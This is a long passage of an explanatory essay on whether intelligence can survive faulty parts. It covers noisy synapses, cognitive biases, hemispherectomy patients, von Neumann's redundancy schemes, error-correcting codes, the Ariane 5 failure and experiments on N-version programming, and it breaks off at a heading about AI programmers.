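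The brain also has the sudden jumps that worried Parnas in software, since a neuron either fires or it doesn't. Carandini (2004), in *Amplification of Trial-to-Trial Response Variability by Neurons in Visual Cortex*, recorded neurons that respond very differently each time an animal sees the same thing. The voltage inside them varied surprisingly little between showings, but the firing threshold turned these small differences into large ones. Turing had described the same effect in 1950, noting that a small error in the size of an incoming nerve impulse can make a large difference to the outgoing one.

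*Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* describes a computer simulation of a piece of cortex in which these effects add up quickly. Researchers restarted the simulation many times from identical conditions, and the runs soon diverged. When they switched off every source of noise except synaptic failure, the runs diverged almost as fast. It seems that no two moments of thought ever produce the same sequence of spikes, so whatever stays stable in a mind must be stable at a higher level than individual spikes.

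Rusakov and colleagues asked whether noisy synapses are "a bug" or "a feature", and their answer is mixed. Noise helps a neuron whose threshold is too high for the signals it receives, because random variation pushes a few of them over it. In their model of a neuron with 50 inputs, adding 5% variability to the inputs' strength made the neuron spike fairly reliably, where it had rarely spiked before. But making the neuron more excitable, without any noise, made it spike even more reliably. In theory, a neuron with a perfectly adjusted threshold does best without noise, but real neurons keep readjusting as the brain learns, so they may never reach that threshold.

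Energy provides a better defence. Releasing neurotransmitter takes a lot of it, and a neuron can fire only so many spikes, so much of a perfectly transmitted input would be wasted. For reasonable firing rates, the release probabilities that carry the most information per release lie between 0.2 and 0.8, which matches what experimenters measure. *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* similarly suggests that failed transmissions may save resources. But this doesn't explain why the effect of successful releases varies. Rusakov and colleagues found no general benefit in this variation and suspected that the theory is missing something.

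### The mind's own bugs

Wood took his view of the brain from Gary Marcus's book *Kluge* (2008), which is about the whole mind and barely covers single cells. "Kluge" is an engineer's word for a solution that is clumsy but surprisingly effective. According to *Disassembling the Mind?* (2010), a review in a philosophy journal, a 1962 article popularized the term and defined it more negatively, as a collection of badly matched parts "forming a distressing whole".

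In the passage that Wood quoted from the book, Marcus lists what he calls the "bugs" in our cognitive makeup, including confirmation bias (paying more attention to evidence for what one already believes), anchoring (letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it), framing (choosing differently when the same choice is reworded), false memory, poor self-control and a vulnerability to mental disorders. Marcus blames evolution, which has to build on whatever is already there. In *Swirling synapses*, a review of the book, Siegal (2008) describes the result as two systems that often conflict, an old one that is fast and automatic and a newer one that is slow and deliberate.

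These flaws resemble software bugs more closely than synaptic failures do. Synapses fail at random, and neighbouring synapses compensate. Anchoring and framing affect nearly everyone in the same direction, as a design fault would, so asking ten people will not reliably cancel them out. If people can be intelligent despite such flaws, then a system can be intelligent despite some faults that all its copies share.

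Framing, one of the items on the list, is a problem for two of the arguments about AI. Bastounis and colleagues treat giving the same answer to differently worded versions of a question as the core of human intelligence, and Marcus made a similar demand of AI in his later reply with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. People generally answer consistently when asked who is taller, which is the example Bastounis and colleagues use. They are less consistent when the same medical treatment is described by how many patients it saves or by how many die, so they would fail a test that demanded complete consistency.

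The essay *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* contains the fullest criticism of the book. It complains that Marcus moves too quickly from finding an error to declaring a kluge. An apparent flaw might be a clumsy leftover, as Marcus believes. But it might also be:

- an adaptation that solves a problem we have overlooked,
- a trade-off, in which improving one ability would make another worse, or
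- a mismatch, in which a habit that once served people well misfires in modern life.

A smoke alarm illustrates how an adaptation can look like a flaw. Suppose that missing a real fire does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. The alarm should then go off whenever the chance of fire is above 1 in 1,001. A less sensitive alarm would do more harm, even though nearly all of this one's alarms may be false and it would look broken to anyone who counted only its mistakes. The essay gives a similar explanation for men who overestimate women's sexual interest in them.

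Memory is an example of how a trade-off might work. Marcus thinks we would be much better off with a computer's kind of memory, which stores each item at an address and goes straight to it. According to the essay, he ignores the resources needed to store and search everything. It cites a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Jeffrey Elman, who tried to teach a neural network grammatical relationships. With an extensive memory, the network failed to learn core concepts. When Elman made it forget everything after a few words, it learned some basic rules, and as he gradually lengthened its memory, it learned more than the unrestricted network had.

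Siegal made a similar point about language. Marcus counts it as flawed because so many words and sentences are ambiguous, but Siegal argued that without ambiguity we would lose much of our humour. Siegal also noted that cultures differ in how well they reason about mathematics and science, so the mind's flaws can't all be equally entrenched in everyone.

Some of the evidence has also not held up. Marcus cited experiments in which people walked more slowly after reading words about old age, or did better at trivia after thinking about professors, but later researchers could not reproduce these results. The essay's author still accepts that Marcus could find enough sound experiments today to make his point. Everyday experience is enough to show that people misremember things and talk themselves into what they want to believe.

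### Living with half a brain

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one of the brain's two hemispheres to stop severe epilepsy. This seems far more drastic than the failure of a synapse, yet patients often function remarkably well afterward.

*Reorganization of the Social Brain* describes four adults who had such an operation between the ages of 3 months and 20 years, three on the right side and one on the left. All four had finished high school. The three with only a left hemisphere had an average IQ of 94, compared with 99 for four people with whole brains. Their verbal scores were nearly the same (100 against 104), but their perceptual scores were clearly lower (84 against 95).

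Four cases show that such an outcome is possible, but not that it is usual, and the patients who can take part in a long study tend to be the more able ones. *Structural White Matter Correlates of the Crowding Effect* shows how strong this selection can be. Its researchers enrolled 34 people with one disconnected hemisphere and had to exclude nine who could not complete the brain scan.

Larger groups of patients give a more mixed picture. *Hemihydranencephaly* cites a study by Pulsifer and colleagues of 71 children who had surgery at an average age of about seven, and whose cognitive performance changed little afterwards. *The role of early immunotherapy in rasmussen's encephalitis* summarises a 2024 study of 44 patients with Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammatory disease that affects one side of the brain. Cognitive function stayed stable in 64% of them, and 74% had functional use of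 their hands. "Stable" means no worse than before, and many of these patients were already seriously ill. The same review mentions six patients who all recovered a "normal" verbal IQ, but it counts anything above 70 as normal, which includes about 98% of the general population.

*Modified Vertical Parasagittal Sub-Insular Hemispherotomy* reports on 23 patients. At their last check-up, six (26%) were so severely cognitively impaired that they had no prospect of taking part in society, although most of the six had been impaired before surgery. All the others could attend a normal school or one adapted to their problems with movement, and two had finished university and held driving licences. The surgeons had no test scores to measure the change.

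The remaining hemisphere does this through spare capacity and plasticity, the ability of brain tissue to change its connections and take on new functions. Language usually depends mostly on the left hemisphere, but the right can acquire it. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* reports that when a person is born with one hemisphere, it can contain maps of both the left and right halves of the visual field. It also describes a woman who grew up without her left temporal lobe, where much of language normally resides, and speaks English and Russian.

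The takeover is imperfect. People with one hemisphere recognise words and faces less well than other people do. Patients who lose the language-dominant hemisphere do worse on language and verbal IQ than those who lose the other one. Smaller operations can cause less impairment. *Large-scale resculpting of cortical circuits in children after surgical resection* reports largely normal visual perception in nine children, whose operations ranged from the removal of a small area to a complete hemispherectomy.

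The half of the brain that surgeons removed had often been damaged for years, sometimes since before birth, so the other half had time to take over part of its work. Someone who lost a healthy half might not cope as well. But these patients also show that a missing hemisphere can be easier to live with than a malfunctioning one. In a seizure, large numbers of neurons fire together abnormally, and this can spread from the diseased hemisphere to the healthy one. In one series of 40 patients in the review of Rasmussen's encephalitis, cognitive problems improved after surgery.

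### How far the counterexample reaches

If the claim that defects prevent intelligence applies to everything, the human brain refutes it, because the brain is intelligent and has defects. This is true whether or not brains are like computers, and would be true even if nobody ever built an intelligent machine.

A sceptic can still claim that defects preclude intelligence in software, even if they don't in brains. Lanier had already taken this position when he contrasted programs with genes, and a brain that runs well on unreliable synapses fits that contrast. Turing's 1950 paper contains part of a reply. A digital computer with enough memory and speed can imitate any machine that moves between separate states. The nervous system is not quite such a machine, but Turing thought a computer could imitate it so closely that a questioner would not notice the difference. If he was right, a program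 could be as intelligent as a brain.

Suppose programmers simulated a brain in full detail, including synapses that fail at random. The simulated brain would cope with those failures just as a real one does. But a bug in the code that updates the neurons could affect every neuron at once, and averaging across neurons would not correct it. So the brain shows that a network can tolerate faults in its own units, but not that the code that runs the network can tolerate bugs.

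The brain's history also limits the comparison. Animals have had unreliable nerve cells for hundreds of millions of years, and those whose nervous systems couldn't cope left no descendants. Synaptic failures now come close to meeting Parnas's conditions for fail-soft software. They are common, but they occur at a fairly steady rate, mostly independently, in an organ with plenty of spare capacity, and a lost signal seldom matters because another soon follows. Other faults can be disastrous. A small stroke in the brainstem, which keeps a person breathing and carries commands to the body, can kill or paralyse. People missing a hemisphere still depend on a working brainstem. Software has no such history of selection unless its developers deliberately expose it to faults and keep the versions that survive.

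Marcus's critics raise a different doubt, about whether the brain's supposed defects are defects at all. A defect is a departure from some standard, and people can choose the standard to suit their purpose. *Identification of interacting neural populations* makes the same point about neural noise, a label researchers give to variation they don't understand or don't need for the task at hand. If noisy synapses save energy and forgetting helps people learn, calling them bugs is misleading, and Wood's comparison with buggy software is somewhat weaker, because the leap-year bug has no such benefit.

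This doubt weakens the comparison with bugs more than it weakens the counterexample. The sceptics' arithmetic depends on whether parts work, not why they fail. A synapse that stays silent to save energy has still failed to pass on that signal, and a false memory is still false even if the system that produced it is a good trade-off. Some of the body's flaws also look like design mistakes. The human retina is backwards, so the optic nerve has to pass through it, leaving a blind spot in each eye. Few people notice, because the two blind spots cover different parts of the scene and the brain fills in what is missing.

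The objections about code and about the brain's history therefore matter most for AI. The counterexample still holds, but because of these objections it can't serve as a guarantee for a particular program. Engineers who want a machine to tolerate faults as well as a brain does will have to build that tolerance in. The mathematician John von Neumann, who was also thinking about neurons, worked out in the early 1950s how much redundancy this would take.

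## The case that redundancy can make unreliable parts reliable

Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, treated errors by a machine's parts as something its designer must plan for, as important as the machine's logic. The work began as five lectures at the California Institute of Technology and appeared in print in 1956. Its machines are networks of simple parts called organs, which could stand for neurons, relays or vacuum tubes. An organ takes in a few on-or-off signals and puts out one. Each time it operates, it has the same probability *e* of putting out the wrong signal.

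Without precautions, errors accumulate and make a long calculation unreliable. Von Neumann's example was a memory made of a single organ, which holds a signal by feeding its output back into its input. If *e* is 1%, the chance that the memory still holds the right value after *s* cycles is ½ + ½ × 0.98ˢ, which is 57% after 100 cycles and barely above 50% after 300. In addition, a network that delivers its answer on one line can't be more reliable than its last organ, because nothing comes after that organ to correct its errors.

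### A voter that makes mistakes

An obvious remedy is to build three copies of a machine, give them the same input and accept the answer that at least two of them produce. But the part that counts the votes is as unreliable as the other parts. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, called this a "Who will watch the watchman" problem. Von Neumann dealt with it by working out what happens when the vote-counting part also makes mistakes. Bach and Lanier later raised the same worry about programs that check other programs.

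Suppose each copy is wrong with probability *h*, independently of the others. All three are wrong with probability *h*³, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3*h*²(1 − *h*), so the majority is wrong with probability 3*h*² − 2*h*³. The final answer is wrong if the majority is right and the voter errs, or if the majority is wrong and the voter passes it on correctly. (If the majority and the voter both go wrong, their mistakes cancel, because a signal has only two values.) Adding the two cases gives

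voted error = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*h*² − 2*h*³)

If three copies of a machine are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. A voter that errs 1% of the time raises the total error to about 3.7%. A second round combines three of these groups, using nine machines and three voters, and adds a fourth voter to compare their answers. This lowers the error to 1.4%. Further rounds can lower it only to about 1.03%, because the last voter still errs 1% of the time.

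So the regress of checkers checking checkers does no harm here, because no checker has to be perfect or have a better one above it. Checkers that each fail one time in 100 can keep the whole system's error rate at about one in 97.

This works only if the voters are reliable enough. With a voter that errs 20% of the time, the same copies' error rate rises from 10% to 22% after one round, 27% after two and 31% after three, and it keeps rising towards 50%, where the answer carries no information. Von Neumann showed that the voter's error rate, *e*, must be below 1/6. A vote can increase the distance between the copies' error rate and 50% by at most half, and the voter's own mistakes then multiply that distance by 1 − 2*e*. When *e* is 1/6, this factor is 2/3, which cancels even the largest possible gain because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.

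### From one vote to a whole machine

The formula applies when the three inputs should agree. In a working machine they usually carry different messages, because calculations combine different pieces of information. A single wrong input can then make the output wrong, and the probability of error can rise from *h* to as much as *e* + 3*h* at each step.

Von Neumann therefore put a vote before every working step. He made three copies of each earlier stage, used votes to correct errors in their signals, and had the working organ combine the results. If *h* is the error rate before the vote, *v* the rate after it, and *e* the organ's own error rate, the working organ produces an error rate of at most *e* + 3*v*. Errors don't build up if this is no larger than *h*, because the next step then starts with signals at least as reliable as the last step's. That is possible only if *e* is below 0.73%.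 With organs that err 0.41% of the time, for example, the error rate on each output stays within 2% however long the chain of steps. Von Neumann noted that the 0.73% limit isn't fundamental, since voting more often between steps could raise it, but no amount of voting with these organs can raise it above 1/6.

This method needs an impractical number of parts. Each stage needs three copies of everything before it, so the number of parts roughly triples with every step in the longest chain. A chain of 160 steps, which von Neumann thought quite ordinary for a calculation, would need about 3¹⁶⁰, or 2 × 10⁷⁶, parts. That was more than his figure for the number of electrons in the universe.

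### Bundles in place of single lines

His other method, multiplexing, avoids this explosion and also removes the limit set by the last organ. It replaces each line with a bundle of *N* lines meant to carry the same signal. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on and "no" if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. One dead organ changes only one line, so a malfunction requires many organs to fail at once.

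To calculate with bundles, the designer replaces each organ with *N* organs, each of which takes one line from every incoming bundle. This spreads errors. Suppose bundles have five lines and an organ turns on when at least two of its three inputs are on. Two of the incoming bundles should be on, but each has one line wrongly off. The third is correctly off. If the two bad lines go to different organs, only three of the five outgoing lines are on, so the error has grown from one line in five to two in five.

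Von Neumann followed the working organs with a "restoring organ", which acts like an amplifier on a long telephone line. It splits every line into three, shuffles the copies and sends them in threes to majority voters. If 20% of the lines are wrong, one pass reduces this to 10.4% and a second to 3%, ignoring new voter errors. The formula is again 3*h*² − 2*h*³, where *h* is the fraction of lines that are wrong before the pass.

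The shuffling matters because the three lines that come from one split are identical. A vote among them would repeat any mistake, so the wiring has to send them to different voters. If a memory feeds its output back to its input without shuffling, every signal returns to the organ it came from, and the bundle is just *N* separate memories, each losing its contents as fast as the single one did. Von Neumann admitted that he had "carefully sidestepped" how to choose a shuffle that keeps errors independent. He suggested a wiring pattern that he thought would work, but did not prove that it would.

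He did the full calculation for an organ whose output is off only when both its inputs are on. Engineers now call it a NAND gate and can build any logic circuit from it. Multiplexing works with these gates only if *e* is below 1.07%. Above that, even enormous bundles malfunction too often. With *e* at 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in about 2.7% of operations, a bundle of 5,000 in four per million, and a bundle of 10,000 in fewer than two per ten billion. Beyond that, about every 1,150 extra lines make a malfunction ten times rarer. In a 2010 edition, the editor recalculated these figures and found somewhat higher risks, but slightly larger bundles offset them.

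### A computer and a brain

Von Neumann applied the calculation to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. The tubes operate 1.4 × 10¹³ times in eight hours, so for the machine to run that long, on average, between errors, no more than one operation in 1.4 × 10¹³ can go wrong. That requires bundles of about 14,000 lines. Each original tube is replaced by three layers of 14,000 tubes (one to calculate and two to restore the signal), so the machine needs about 105 million tubes. Von Neumann called this impractical for the technology of the time, but he pointed out that increasing the bundles by a quarter, to 17,500 lines, would make the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

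He assumed that the human nervous system has 10¹³ organs, counting the endings of nerve fibres as well as whole neurons, and that each operates ten times a second. People hardly ever suffer a serious error of this kind, so he allowed one in 10,000 years, which requires bundles of 28,000 lines. But if the brain works this way, most of those 10¹³ organs are already redundant, and correcting for this lowers the figure to 23,000 lines. Allowing a serious error every six months would reduce it only to 19,000.

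A multiplexed machine needs only about 1,150 more lines in each bundle to perform ten times as many operations, so its redundancy has to grow only with the logarithm of its workload. This is directly relevant to Dijkstra's arithmetic, in which every extra component makes a faultless program less likely. If random faults below the threshold are the only problem, the machine needs nowhere near the infinite resources that Bach predicted.

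Von Neumann doubted that the brain is such a machine. He thought his scheme was too rigid, and the brain seemed to mix on-off signals with continuously varying quantities. The brain also seemed to work in much shorter chains. A signal may pass through only about ten synapses between the senses and the muscles, which gives errors little chance to build up. He wanted readers to take even plausible explanations of nervous activity "with a very large grain of salt".

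Synapses are also too unreliable to be the organs in von Neumann's network. Multiplexing tolerates organs that err about 1% of the time, but most synapses fail to release neurotransmitter about half the time. A brain may still use the same statistical principle.

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, whose model of neurons von Neumann had used, remembered von Neumann as unhappy with the result. McCulloch wrote in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann "had to suppose neurons better than he could expect in real brains", and far too many of them. Von Neumann asked McCulloch to take up the problem, and he worked on it for years, at first mostly alone.

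McCulloch came to think that von Neumann had chosen his assumptions badly. Von Neumann had built everything from one logical function, given each neuron only two inputs, and treated every error as if it arose on the output fibre. With two-input neurons that err once in 200 times, he needed ranks of about 5,000 neurons to reduce malfunctions to one in a million. McCulloch's colleague Leo Verbeek let every neuron receive all the lines of each bundle, and needed ranks of only ten. This comparison assumes that a neuron with many inputs errs no more often than one with two, which may be optimistic because the many-input neuron is more complicated.

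Two other colleagues, Jack Cowan and Shmuel Winograd, did better still by having many neurons share many functions, instead of having a whole rank of neurons repeat one. McCulloch compared asking what a particular neuron does in their networks to asking what the third letter of English words does. These networks need many more connections.

### Masking faults in hardware

Engineers have used redundancy in three ways. They can mask a fault, so the correct output continues without interruption. They can detect the fault and recover by repeating the work or switching to a spare. Or they can let the system adapt, so the surviving parts take over the failed part's work. A review by Nelson, an engineer at Auburn University, divides fault handling into detection, masking, confinement, reconfiguration and repair, and recovery. Real machines often combine several of these.

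Triple modular redundancy descends directly from von Neumann's voting. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) wanted computers to survive space and military missions during which nobody could repair them. If a module survives the mission with probability *R*, and the voter is perfect, a trio survives with probability 3*R*² − 2*R*³. This is von Neumann's formula with the chance of success in place of the chance of error. When *R* is below 0.5, the trio does worse than a single module, because the majority is then more likely to have failed than to be working.

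Where the designer puts the votes matters. A computer that fails at a constant rate has a 37% chance of running for as long as its average time to failure. Triplicating the entire computer reduces this to 31%, because by then two of the three copies have probably failed. Lyons and Vanderkulk instead divided the computer into 67 modules and triplicated each one. Two faults then cause a failure only if they occur in the same trio, and the chance of survival rises to 95%, using 3.2 times as much equipment as a single computer.

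Lyons and Vanderkulk also triplicated the voters, so that each copy of a module gets its input from its own voter. A broken voter then spoils only one copy, and the next vote corrects the error. Dividing the machine into smaller modules improves reliability until the voting circuits are as large as the modules they serve. In this example, that happens at about 1,000 modules, with a 98.8% chance of survival and about six times the original equipment. This is far less than von Neumann's factor of 42,000, mainly because the parts were much more reliable to begin with. Lyons and Vanderkulk called redundancy a supplement to reliable parts and simple design, and thought it of little use to a system that was unreliable without it.

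The guidance computer of the Saturn V rocket used this method. Avižienis (1969), in *Design Methods for Fault-Tolerant Navigation Computers*, reported that its designers divided the logic into seven modules, made three copies of each and used voting on about 13 outputs per module. From a simulation, they predicted that this redundancy would reduce the logic's risk of failure during a 250-hour mission from 2.7% to 0.08%.

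Masking also hides the faults it corrects. A trio of modules with one failed still gives correct answers but has no protection against a second failure, so the Saturn designers added circuits to report any vote that was not unanimous. An earlier astronomy satellite, which used groups of two or four electronic components in place of single ones, had no such reporting. Avižienis noted that its ground crews could not detect a failed component until it had caused a whole circuit to fail.

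### Codes that find the wrong digit

Storing a number three times is a wasteful way to correct an occasional bit flip. Bell Telephone Laboratories had two computers with 8,900 relays (electrical switches) between them, and two or three relays failed each day. The machines checked for errors and halted a calculation when they found one, which was a nuisance when they ran unattended over a weekend. In *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, Hamming (1950) worked out how a machine could correct the error and continue.

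His method adds digits that make certain groups of positions contain an even number of ones. To protect four digits of data, it places them in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and puts check digits in positions 1, 2 and 4:

- The digit in position 1 makes positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 even.
- The digit in position 2 makes positions 2, 3, 6 and 7 even.
- The digit in position 4 makes positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 even.

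The library's due date of the 13th, 1101 in binary, becomes 1010101 in this code. If the last digit flips, the computer reads 1010100 and finds an odd number of 1s in all three groups. Only position 7 belongs to all three, so the computer flips that digit back. Every other position belongs to its own combination of groups, so the checks can locate any single wrong digit, including a wrong check digit.

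Two flips in the same word defeat this code. If positions 6 and 7 both change, only the first group is odd, which points to position 1. The computer then changes a digit that was right and reads the date as the 14th. Hamming added an eighth digit that makes the total number of ones even. After two flips the total is still even although one of the groups is odd, so the computer can detect the two errors and at least reject the number.

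Hamming's code uses seven digits to protect four digits of data, far fewer than the 12 needed to keep three copies, and the advantage grows with length. By Hamming's rule, 64 digits of data need only eight more to correct any single error and detect any double error. Computer memories still use codes of this kind. They protect a number while it is stored or sent along a wire, but they don't check a multiplication, because its result is a new number. To protect the multiplication, a designer has to repeat the calculation, add a special check on the arithmetic, or use something like Cowan and Winograd's networks.

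### Detecting a fault and recovering

Spares improve reliability more when a system can detect which part has failed. Suppose a system has three units, each with a 10% chance of failing during a mission. If all three run and a perfect voter takes the majority output, the system fails when at least two units fail, which has a 2.8% chance of happening. If one unit runs at a time and a perfect monitor switches to a spare after each failure, the system fails only when all three units have failed, and the risk drops to 0.1%. If the monitor misses one failure in 20, the risk is about 0.6%, and missed failures account for most of it.

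Avižienis was working on such a machine at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for missions to the outer planets. The STAR (Self-Testing-And-Repairing) computer kept spares switched off, which saved power and probably reduced wear. It identified brief faults and repeated the affected calculations, and it replaced units that had permanent faults. He acknowledged that all its advantages depended on the monitor, and that the lack of sufficiently reliable monitors was the main reason aerospace computers did not yet work this way. Telephone engineers already used a simpler version. Bell's first electronic switching system, a forerunner of the telephone software that McCarthy cited against Parnas, had duplicate computers and extensive programs for diagnosing faults.

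Recovery can also deal with some software faults. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, analysed failures of a commercial fault-tolerant system and found that administration and software were the main causes. He wanted each software module to be "fail-fast". *Background on “fail fast”* (2024), a blog post about statistical computing, quotes his definition that such a module either works correctly or detects the fault, signals failure and stops. Stopping is inconvenient, but it prevents the module from passing wrong results to everything that depends on it.

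Another program then has to take over from the stopped one. Gray recommended running programs in pairs, with one working and the other ready to take over, and grouping changes to data into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all. If a program fails halfway through a bank transfer, the transaction mechanism undoes any changes already made, and the backup program starts again from the data as it was before the transfer.

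This helps because the faults that survive testing are often transient, like the elusive design faults that Avižienis and colleagues later described. If a coincidence spoils one attempt in 1,000 and the next attempt is independent, both fail only once in a million. But the library's leap-year bug would spoil every attempt, and no monitor would detect it because the program neither crashes nor reports an error.

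### Adapting to the parts that remain

Masking and recovery both aim to restore the system as it was before the fault, while adaptation changes the system. Some computers adapt by reorganising themselves without the failed part. Avižienis called these only "partially fault-tolerant" because they have less computing capacity afterwards, and he thought them unsuitable for a spacecraft that needs its full capacity near the end of a mission. For other purposes, a working computer with less capacity is much better than none, and designing for this outcome is called graceful degradation.

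The patients who live with one hemisphere show how much a brain can reorganise itself after damage. Von Neumann's networks can't do this because their wiring is fixed, but training can change the weights of a damaged neural network.

### Independent faults

All the voting results assume that faults are independent, meaning that a mistake by one copy does not make a mistake by another more likely. Von Neumann stated this as a condition of his formula and shuffled the lines to preserve it. He also assumed that every organ errs at the same constant rate, which he called unrealistic because a real organ's reliability may depend on its inputs, age and surroundings.

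In hardware, engineers can do a lot to make the assumption true. They can separate a computer's three channels and isolate them electrically, so that a short circuit in one doesn't reach the others. Avižienis warned that a fault affecting two channels at once would get past the voters. He expected the problem to grow as manufacturers packed circuits closer together, because physical damage or outside interference would be more likely to affect several at once.

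Designers can protect a system against some disturbances that affect every part at once, if they know what to expect. An anaesthetic shifts the firing thresholds of many neurons in the same direction, yet patients under surgical anaesthesia keep breathing. McCulloch and his colleagues designed networks that likewise keep working when all their thresholds shift together. This protection comes from the design of the network, and a vote among identical copies doesn't provide it.

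When copies always fail together, the term 3*h*² − 2*h*³ in von Neumann's formula becomes *h*. Three copies that are each wrong 10% of the time, with a voter that errs 1% of the time, then give a wrong answer 10.8% of the time, which is slightly worse than one copy with no voter. Three copies of the library's program fail together in this way whenever the leap-year bug is triggered.

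## The case that redundancy does not cure shared faults

When copies of a program share a design fault, a vote among them can be unanimous and still wrong. This can be worse than having a single copy, because people treat agreement as a sign that an answer is right, and an alarm triggered by disagreement won't go off.

### Two guidance units with one bug

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course less than 40 seconds into its flight, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to two inertial reference systems, the units that measure a rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup, with identical hardware and software.

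Both units were running a routine that aligned their sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because of a requirement from Ariane 4, where it let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly. The routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format to a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 reached much higher horizontal velocities early in its flight than Ariane 4 had, so the number exceeded that limit and the conversion failed.

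The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such exception. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped one 72-millisecond cycle later for the same reason. The active unit then sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket turned so sharply that it began to break up.

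Gray called a unit "fail-fast" if it stops when it detects a fault. Stopping makes sense if a healthy backup can take over. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, the rocket's builders had been thinking of random hardware failures, which rarely strike two units at once. As a result, a design error switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The board wanted engineers to assume that software is faulty until the best available methods show it to be correct. It also suggested that the units could have kept running and supplied their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

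Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of exception and protected four of them. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, so they left them unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. They were wrong about one of them, and the second unit contained the same mistake.

### Writing the same program several times

An obvious remedy for faults shared by identical copies is to make the copies different. In the late 1970s Avižienis and his colleague Chen proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from the same specification without consulting one another. All the versions run on the same input, and a voter accepts the majority's output.

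If the versions fail independently, they will very rarely fail together. Some supporters concluded that each version would need less testing than a program used alone.

By the mid-1980s engineers were using pairs of separately written programs. The Airbus A310 had two for the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. Both systems could respond safely to a disagreement, but neither could detect when both programs made the same mistake.

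### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification and told them not to discuss it. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of radar echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produced 241 results for each input.

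Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from those of a reference program that had been through several million tests. The students had written good programs. Six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But 1,255 inputs caused two or more versions to fail together, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

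Some joint failures would happen by coincidence. To find out how many, Knight and Leveson took each version's own failure rate and calculated *P*₀, the chance that no version fails on a given input, and *P*₁, the chance that exactly one does. If failures are independent, the chance that two or more fail is

*P*(two or more) = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁

If failures were independent, a million inputs would produce about 126 joint failures on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number was 100 standard deviations higher. A difference of more than 2.33 standard deviations was enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

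The students made some of the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in pure mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed occurred at both universities, so the students could not have picked them up from one another. Even the programmer who knew most about this kind of software shared several faults with others.

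Programs can fail together even when their authors do not make the same mistake, because some inputs are harder than others, and keeping the programming teams apart does not change that. Suppose that no version ever fails on 90% of inputs, and that on the other 10% each version fails one time in ten, independently of the others. Each version then has an overall failure rate of 1%. Multiplying the overall rates of two versions predicts that they will fail together on one input in 10,000. They will actually do so on one in 1,000, because all their failures occur on the hard inputs.

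### What imperfect diversity is worth

Avižienis and his former students blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and argued that a more disciplined one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that nobody had shown this. A NASA group had since tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs. Its programmers had used a method close to the one the critics recommended, but their programs did not fail independently either.

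A better defence of redundancy is that voting helps even when versions share faults, as Knight and Leveson's figures show. Their single versions failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and groups of three, taking a majority vote, failed on about 40. Voting therefore prevented about 94% of failures, though the groups would have failed on only about one input in a million if the failures had been independent. In the NASA experiment, the average failure rate fell from 0.6% for single versions to 0.02% for groups of three.

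Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, also concluded that experiments show diverse software to be more reliable "on average" than a single version. But three versions cost much more than one, so it is fairer to compare them with a single program developed with the whole budget. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment that had compared N-version programming with other ways to spend the money. Adding two more versions to any of their six faultless programs would not have made it more reliable.

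### A floor under the error rate

A small shared fault can set a limit on what voting achieves. Suppose each copy of a system errs 10% of the time, and for 2 of those 10 percentage points all the copies err together. In the other 98% of cases, each copy errs independently with a probability of 8/98, or about 8.2%. Applying von Neumann's formula to those cases, with a perfect voter and three copies, gives

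voted error = 0.02 + 0.98 × (3 × 0.082² − 2 × 0.082³) ≈ 3.9%

Without the shared fault it would be 2.8%, so the difference looks modest at first. It grows as the designer adds copies:

| Copies | All errors independent | 2 points shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.03% |

No number of copies can bring the error rate below 2%. After the first few copies, the money is better spent on finding the shared fault, since halving the errors it causes would lower the limit to 1%.

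### The same experiment with AI programmers

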